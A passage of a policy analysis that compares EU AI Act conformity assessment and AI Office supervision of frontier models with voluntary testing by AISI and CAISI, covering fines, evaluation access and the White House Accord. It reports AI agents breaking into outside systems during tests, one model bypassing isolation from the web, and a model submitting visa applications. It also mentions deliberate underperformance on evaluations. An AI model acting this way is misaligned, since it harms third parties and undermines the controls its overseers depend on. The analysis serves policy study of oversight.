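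In exceptional cases, an authority can let a system onto its national market before the assessment is finished, for example to protect public security or people's lives. The permission is temporary, and the provider still has to complete the assessment.

### Monitoring after the sale

The provider must collect information on how the system performs in use, following a monitoring plan that is part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a voluntary template. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers.

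Providers also have to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a provider could have to report that its CV-screening tool had illegally rejected women.

### Three examples

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Annex III lists this use, and the exemption is unlikely to apply because ranking people on their personal characteristics is probably profiling. The company tests whether the software treats comparable applicants differently, writes instructions for recruiters and makes sure they can overrule the ranking. It then completes the three checks in Annex VI, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the software.

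The Annex VI procedure does not require anyone outside the company to read the technical documentation or run the software. The first independent reader may be an official who requests the file after an applicant complains, perhaps years later. If the company chose an easy test for discrimination, the procedure gives no outsider a chance to object before the tool reaches employers.

A system that identifies people in a crowd by comparing their faces with a watchlist falls under biometrics. Its use must first be legal, since the Act bans some kinds of biometric identification. The provider must go to a notified body if harmonised standards and common specifications do not exist, or if it has applied the standards only in part. If it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements, it can choose internal control instead.

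The same system could need an outside examination one year but not the next, only because the EU had published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal. This arrangement makes sense if the standard is precise enough for two competent engineers to reach the same verdict, but if it is vague, the provider both interprets the rule and judges its own compliance. When Annex VII applies to systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

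The third example is software that marks possible tumours on medical scans. EU law sorts medical devices into risk classes, and a notified body must already assess many of the higher-risk ones. If the software needs this assessment, the AI Act treats it as high-risk and adds its own requirements to the assessment. The manufacturer prepares one set of technical documentation and one declaration of conformity covering both laws.

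The Omnibus made this combined assessment more thorough. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that under the original Act, some product procedures required an examination of the AI system but no assessment of the company's quality management. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have required a quality management assessment but deleted the rules on examining and testing the AI system, so for some products an assessor could have looked only at the company. The final law requires both a quality management assessment and an examination of the AI system, and continuing surveillance of the quality management system.

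However, the combined assessment might not cover every requirement of the AI Act. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and providers may then be able to skip the corresponding AI requirements.

Another manufacturer might make diagnostic software to order for one patient. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in high-risk classes, so AI used as a safety component in them is not high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction, because the devices are subject to neither the AI requirements nor outside assessment. The Omnibus did not change the condition that causes this gap.

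### What compliance costs

The Commission estimated in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal that compliance would cost a provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification could cost a further €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, depending on the use.

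These numbers are useful mainly as order-of-magnitude estimates, because they predate the final Act and the Omnibus and average over very different companies. A medical device manufacturer may already have most of a quality management system, whereas a start-up with one hiring tool has to build one from scratch and recover the cost from a single product.

The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that the burden was "heavier than expected", partly because standards and national authorities were late. It simplified documentation for smaller companies and allowed more reuse of product paperwork. Since no provider has yet had to complete the procedure for a high-risk system, there are no actual compliance costs to compare with the Commission's forecast.

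### Does the procedure check documents or behaviour?

Critics often object that conformity assessment checks documents and processes better than it measures what an AI system does, and the text of the Act partly supports this. Under internal control, the provider judges compliance by examining its own technical documentation. A notified body also starts with the documents and has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests are inadequate. AISI, by contrast, starts with the model and chooses its own tests.

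The Act requires providers to test their systems against thresholds they set beforehand, which makes it harder to see a poor result and then decide it was good enough. The more serious weakness is that the provider usually chooses both the test and the passing score. A company can truthfully document that its CV-screening tool passed a test that was always unlikely to reveal discrimination.

Assessors also have good reason to examine processes. Jacobs and colleagues argue that inspecting a system once is inconclusive if it keeps learning or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. How the company responds to changes and unexpected events then matters as much as the test result. An audit of procedures might have found Anthropic's missing classifiers, although the Act's conformity assessment would not have covered them.

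Defenders of conformity assessment can also reply that it assigns responsibility and creates evidence for later enforcement. A named person signs the declaration, the test reports are dated, and the company keeps the files available for ten years. If the CV-screening tool turns out to discriminate, an authority can compare the company's claims with its test results and the tool's logs. The company cannot plausibly deny knowing about a risk that it recorded in its risk assessment. If a developer had tested a model only voluntarily, an investigator might find no such records.

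This reply is more persuasive about what happens after a harm than about preventing one. The records deter careless providers only if authorities are likely to read them, and someone has to notice a problem first. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a ranking tool treated thousands of others. The objection is therefore strongest against internal control, where no outsider examines the documents or the system's behaviour before sale, and weaker against the Annex VII route, where a notified body can test the system and return for audits.

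### When the system changes

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A manufacturer that sells the same product for years and occasionally redesigns it can apply this rule easily. AI systems often change much more frequently, and the effects of a change may be hard to determine.

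The CV-screening tool described earlier might be built on another company's general-purpose model. If the model's developer releases a new version, the tool may start to rank some applicants differently, even though the recruitment company has not changed its own software. The company then has to rerun its accuracy and bias tests to find out whether the update affects compliance. This means doing much of the work of an assessment before knowing whether a new one is needed. Under internal control, the company also makes that decision itself.

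The Act requires a provider and its model supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. But a small recruitment company may have little power to demand advance notice or detailed test results from a large AI developer.

A provider that holds a certificate from a notified body must tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This is a better check than leaving the decision to the provider, but it could slow frequent updates, including ones that fix faults.

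If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider can describe future changes in the original documentation, and changes within that description do not count as substantial modifications. For example, a provider might plan to retrain its tool every month and set limits on how much its accuracy may change. This works for changes that the provider can predict. It also gives the provider a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as possible, and under internal control no outsider reviews the description beforehand.

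A system can also become less accurate without anyone modifying it. If employers start hiring for new kinds of jobs, a tool trained on older CVs may assess applicants inaccurately. Jacobs and colleagues also mention feedback loops, in which a system's output influences the data it later learns from and gradually makes it more biased. Such a decline may never trigger a new conformity assessment, so the provider has to catch it through its own monitoring. Annex VII adds regular outside audits of the provider's procedures, but Annex VI has no equivalent.

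A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new requirements take effect can generally keep selling it without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore keep using an old CV-screening tool that has never undergone a conformity assessment, while a competitor that redesigned its tool to reduce bias would have to complete the full assessment.

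## How the EU supervises general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act cover the frontier model on which a product such as a CV-screening tool is built. They apply to the same models that AISI and CAISI test, and they bind the provider whether or not it wants to cooperate.

### Which models carry systemic risk

A general-purpose model counts as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* confirms.

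Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and a developer can estimate when planning a training run whether the model will exceed that threshold. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore know about most large models well before their release.

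The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as the number of users and access to tools. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider such a designation must wait at least six months and offer new reasons.

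The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice thought the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would soon be too low. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The experts wanted the Commission to update it and let providers contest the presumption quickly. This seems sensible, since demanding tests are more useful for a model with new abilities than for one that many others have overtaken.

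### The duties in the Act

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model may count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and can generate language, images or video. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give the AI Office this documentation on request. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only the last two duties apply to open-source models, unless they carry systemic risk.

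For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
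- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The law firm WSGR notes that providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code requires a provider to write and test

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a procedure for meeting these short duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a Safety and Security Framework, a document in which a company explains how it manages systemic risk.

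In the framework, the company divides each main risk into tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the protections it will need at each one. It also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

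The company defines an acceptable level of risk, but it must justify its criteria, leave a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. It could still set lenient risk tiers. However, the AI Office receives its reasoning around the time of release, whereas under internal control no outsider sees that reasoning at that stage.

Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This list is broader than CAISI's mandate, which concentrates on weapons and hacking. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

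The tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Testers have to elicit at least as much capability from the model as a realistic attacker could, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which guards against the low scores that hurried tests can produce.

The company then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, in which it argues that the model's risks are acceptable and identifies conditions that would undermine the argument. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official might see from these samples that a model failed a task because it refused, in which case the failure is weak evidence about whether the model could do the task.

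The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months. If a planned change would materially undermine the argument that a model is safe, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

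When a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. After learning of the model's involvement, the company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The company must also protect the model from theft by insiders and outside groups. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if the weights of a more capable model are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little.

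### When outsiders must test the model

The Act allows a provider to do its evaluations internally, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide. The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one or the signatories cannot find suitable evaluators.

To use the exception for similarly safe models, a company compares its new model with a reference model that it knows well. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed the full risk assessment, and there must be no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model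 to cause harm.

A new flagship model would usually fail this comparison because it is more capable, while a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might pass. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model that was much better at hacking but no better at chemistry might need outside testing only for hacking.

A company that cannot find evaluators must show that it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could matter quite often, because the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models is thin, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The company has to justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least question its reasons.

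The company chooses the evaluators, but they must not depend on it financially or operationally, and the company must not be able to control their conclusions. It must give them adequate access, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. A body such as METR or AISI could presumably fill the role, in which case the same tests might serve both a voluntary partnership and the Code.

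Outside evaluators also get free access after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and those rules normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. METR had a weaker position in its October review of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

### Who has signed, and what signing means

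The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, a decision it announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It must therefore show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

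Meta has not signed any part of the Code. TechInformed reported that Meta found it too restrictive and that xAI criticized the chapters it rejected for "overreach". DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either. All five companies whose testing agreements CAISI has announced have signed at least the safety chapter, so the two regimes largely supervise the same developers.

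Signing the Code is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 bind companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, as much as those that have, such as OpenAI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it does. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

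Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives the companies that follow it no presumption of conformity. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed only that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a company had followed every measure in the Code and still broken the law, though it would probably be reluctant to punish a company that had followed a document it had endorsed.

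### Dialogues and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which it and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and mitigates risk. It held these dialogues for about a year before it could enforce the rules. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and says that they will continue and may intensify. If the dialogues are not enough, the AI Office can use its formal powers, which include fines.

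Cooperation is also part of the formal procedure. According to Christoph, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it requests access to a model or orders a company to take measures. During the dialogue, the company can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar mechanism.

The AI Office gets technical advice from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead to a systemic-risk designation or an evaluation. The AI Office can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. Its Lead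 Scientific Adviser, a separate appointment, is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose tasks include model testing.

### Comparing the two procedures step by step

| Step | Evaluation by AISI or CAISI | Supervision under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | The developer agrees to give access | The provider must notify the Commission |
| Choosing the tests | The institute | The provider and its outside evaluators, within the Code's requirements |
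| Running the tests | The institute, sometimes with other agencies | The provider's staff and outside evaluators |
| Seeing the results | The institute and the developer; the public sees a part | The AI Office receives a full report; the public may get a summary |
| Deciding on release | The developer | The provider, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |

The AI Office mostly reads about tests that others have run, whereas the institutes test the models themselves. The office can evaluate a model itself, but its ordinary procedure does not require this. If a company's testers overlook a jailbreak, the AI Office is unlikely to find it in the report, but AISI's testers might well find it because they attack the safeguards themselves.

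The institutes also have an advantage in timing, because they often get a model before release, when the developer can still fix it. The AI Office may receive the Model Report on the day of release or slightly later. However, the Code has a guideline of at least 20 business days, while the American executive order on cyber testing sets no minimum.

The AI Office sees more of a company's reasoning than voluntary evaluators do. A Model Report must cover how the company uses the model internally, including to develop or oversee other models. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. CAISI's published terms do not entitle it to such a report, and METR had to negotiate special access to study similar questions at Anthropic.

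These advantages depend on the provider's honesty and skill. In a November 2026 letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (letter summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

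### How much depends on cooperation in practice

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

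That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission was in close contact with both companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each voluntarily given the AI Office some documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name any companies. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked the two companies for more information, including how many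 incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response.

The Act may not cover everything the Commission is asking about. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts testing outside its scope, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code applies throughout a model's life. The case for exemption seems most plausible for an unreleased model and much less plausible for one already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have to rely on companies to volunteer information about how they contain unreleased models during tests.

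In the first four months of enforcement, the AI Office's reported actions were all requests for information. The November letter urged it to go on to evaluate models and, if necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market. The binding regime therefore still relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose and how candidly they answered questions. The AI Office's legal powers mattered when the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic fell short, because it could make a formal request under the Act, while an institute could only have asked again.

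## What happens when a developer refuses or fails

The AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic used the mildest of the powers it gained in August 2026. The office can also test a general-purpose model, order the provider to change the model or take it off the EU market, and fine the provider. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers, so their agreements depend on companies having their own reasons to cooperate. However, the US government has other means of pressure and used some of them in June and July.

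### From a request to a fine

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand technical documentation, training data summaries, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance. Providers can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as well as for not answering. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises them to decide in advance who will handle formal requests and to check the answers for accuracy.

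If the documents don't settle the matter, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must specify the technical means of access and a time limit. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This can include all the access that the provider's own employees have. By contrast, METR got "employee-like access" to Anthropic's systems only because Anthropic offered it.

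The regulation also covers providers that grant access but undermine the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, since a provider could otherwise slow the connection enough to make a test that needs thousands of runs impractical. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which tests they ran.

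Article 93 applies when the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk. According to Christoph, the office can require the provider to comply, to reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers could withdraw it quickly by cutting off European customers. If it has published the weights, a recall can't reach the copies people have already downloaded. In either case, the developer could keep selling the model outside the EU.

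The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In theory, the Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had broken no rule, but that provider would probably struggle to show that it had assessed and reduced the risk properly.

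Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see most of the rest of the file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase it.

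The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101* caps these fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the provider broke its duties under the Act, mishandled a request for information, ignored a required measure or denied access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

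Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures may come from Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act and sets the same maximum for misleading the authorities. A lower maximum for refusing would give a provider with something to hide a good reason to refuse. Under Article 101's single maximum, a provider that blocks an evaluation risks as large a fine as one whose evaluation reveals a breach, although the Commission sets the actual amount according to the gravity and duration of the infringement.

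Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The threat is somewhat smaller for a company whose revenue is growing very fast, because the ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover. The Commission must also consider any commitments the company made during the procedure or under the Code of Practice, which presumably favours companies that signed the Code and kept to it.

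### The first four months of enforcement

By early December 2026, there were no reports that the AI Office had gone beyond requesting information by compelling an evaluation, requiring a measure or imposing a fine. It is hard to say whether this shows patience or weakness.

Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph says the platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers.

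By that standard, the lack of fines for AI models means little so far. It will mean more if the AI Office has still publicly announced no proceedings in 2027, especially since the summer's break-ins gave it an obvious subject to investigate. The comparison has limits, because the officials enforcing the platform law had more staff and could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

### Penalties for high-risk systems

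Under Article 99, national authorities rather than the Commission impose most fines on providers of high-risk systems. Sorena's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Enforcement*, lists the maximum fines, which appear below with the maximum for general-purpose models.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Who usually imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities |
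| Breaking the duties for high-risk systems, including those of notified bodies | €15 million or 3% | National authorities |
| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a system | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities |
| Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, or refusing information or access | €15 million or 3% | The Commission |

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that breached its duties for a CV-screening tool would face a fine of at most €60,000. Article 101 makes no such exception, so a start-up of the same size that offered a general-purpose model could in principle face a fine of €15 million.

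For a high-risk system, losing access to the market may matter more than the fine. If a notified body refuses a certificate for a face recognition system, the system stays off the market, and no authority has to act. But a frontier model can stay on sale while the AI Office investigates it, unless the Commission orders interim measures.

This advantage mostly disappears under internal control, because a provider that wrongly approves its own CV-screening tool can start selling it immediately. No authority has yet fined anyone for breaking the duties for high-risk systems, because those duties start to apply only in December 2027.

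### Why companies keep to voluntary agreements

The same refusals and failures have very different consequences under a testing agreement.

| What happens | General-purpose model in the EU | Testing agreement with AISI or CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds information | Formal request, then a possible fine | The testers work with what they have |
| The developer refuses access to the model | The Commission can demand access and fine a refusal | No test takes place |
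| Tests reveal a serious danger | The Commission can require changes or a withdrawal | The developer decides what to do |
| The developer breaks a promise | A possible fine if the Commission has made the promise binding | Possible bad publicity |

Despite this, the leading American developers have signed agreements and kept giving the institutes access. One reason is that the findings are useful to them. The institutes can find jailbreaks that a company's own staff missed, and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons. A developer has little to gain from a model that helps terrorists, so its interests on this subject are largely the same as the institute's, though they diverge when a finding would delay an important launch.

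Reputation is a weaker incentive than it may seem, because the public can't react to a refusal it doesn't know about. CAISI has disclosed the number of its evaluations without the results, and AISI often leaves out the names of the models. On 4 August 2026, the White House and leading developers met and agreed on a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish the framework and that some smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Because outsiders haven't seen the rules, they can't criticise a company for breaking them.

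Government contracts are another reason to cooperate. A developer that hopes to sell its models to federal agencies would be unwise to offend the government's testers, and a good test result may reassure a cautious buyer. How strong this incentive is is hard to tell, because companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government and rarely say which one led them to cooperate.

Finally, companies may cooperate to avoid stricter laws, or at least to influence them. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, a day after the executive order on cyber testing. A bipartisan draft bill appeared around the same time. But the threat of a federal law has since weakened. President Trump opposes one and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers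 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some states have meanwhile made companies' published safety documents legally enforceable.

Lawsuits put pressure on companies whether or not they have signed an evaluation agreement. OpenAI faces a class action over a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic told prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits can't replace testing, because courts award damages after a harm that a test might have prevented.

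### The record of the 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments that the leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, under President Biden, provide rare evidence of how well such incentives work. The companies made eight commitments, including testing their models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Other companies joined later, bringing the number of companies to 16.

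In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero if it said nothing about how, and it has sensible reasons not to publish details that might help a thief. The study doesn't show that companies broke almost half of their promises, because two years later the public often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. This lack of information undermines the idea that companies will damage their reputations if they break their promises. Wang and colleagues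 concluded that companies making such commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

### The White House Accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. Their agreement, the White House Accord, calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

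- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees this work and receives the reports.

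The Accord deals with how a company organises its checks. The four layers include no testing by a public body and no limit on a model's capabilities. A company could put all four layers in place and still release a model that most outside experts considered too dangerous.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the practices were already common among the signatories. They had not always worked. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the break-in. An internal safety team is of limited use if executives can overrule it without anyone else knowing, so the reports to an independent board committee may be the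 most valuable part of the Accord.

The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it. When reporters asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could respond. Duball notes that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission. That agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public safety promise could be a form of deception.

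The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law or regulation. They disagreed with some of Trump's advisers about how much the Accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as having achieved its goal, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

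In October, a new government task force called the Super Intelligence Force took over the follow-up. It told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force's leaders warned that delays in reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October. They gave themselves 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

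The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on some, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

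These dates make the promises easier to check, since a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by December 31. But the pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any controls. If the companies then keep the auditors' findings private, outsiders will have as much trouble judging compliance as they had with the 2023 commitments.

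### The release restrictions of June and July 2026

The companies had reason to take the task force's warning seriously even though no new rules backed it. In June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a related model for general use. Export controls are binding laws that restrict which technologies a company may supply to foreign users. The administration cited national security and restored access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Also in June, OpenAI said it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests.

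Anthropic had been choosing for itself which organisations got early access to its Mythos cybersecurity model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. One of them said the approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

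The White House disputed this. According to The Next Web, an official told CNBC that companies took part on a "voluntary" basis and that the government did not approve releases. The two accounts may both be true. Under the June executive order, a developer that joins the testing procedure chooses its trusted partners together with the government. Joining could therefore be voluntary, but a company that had joined might still be unable in practice to add a partner to which the government objected. However, the claim about the lists comes from two anonymous sources, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the shutdown of Anthropic's models.

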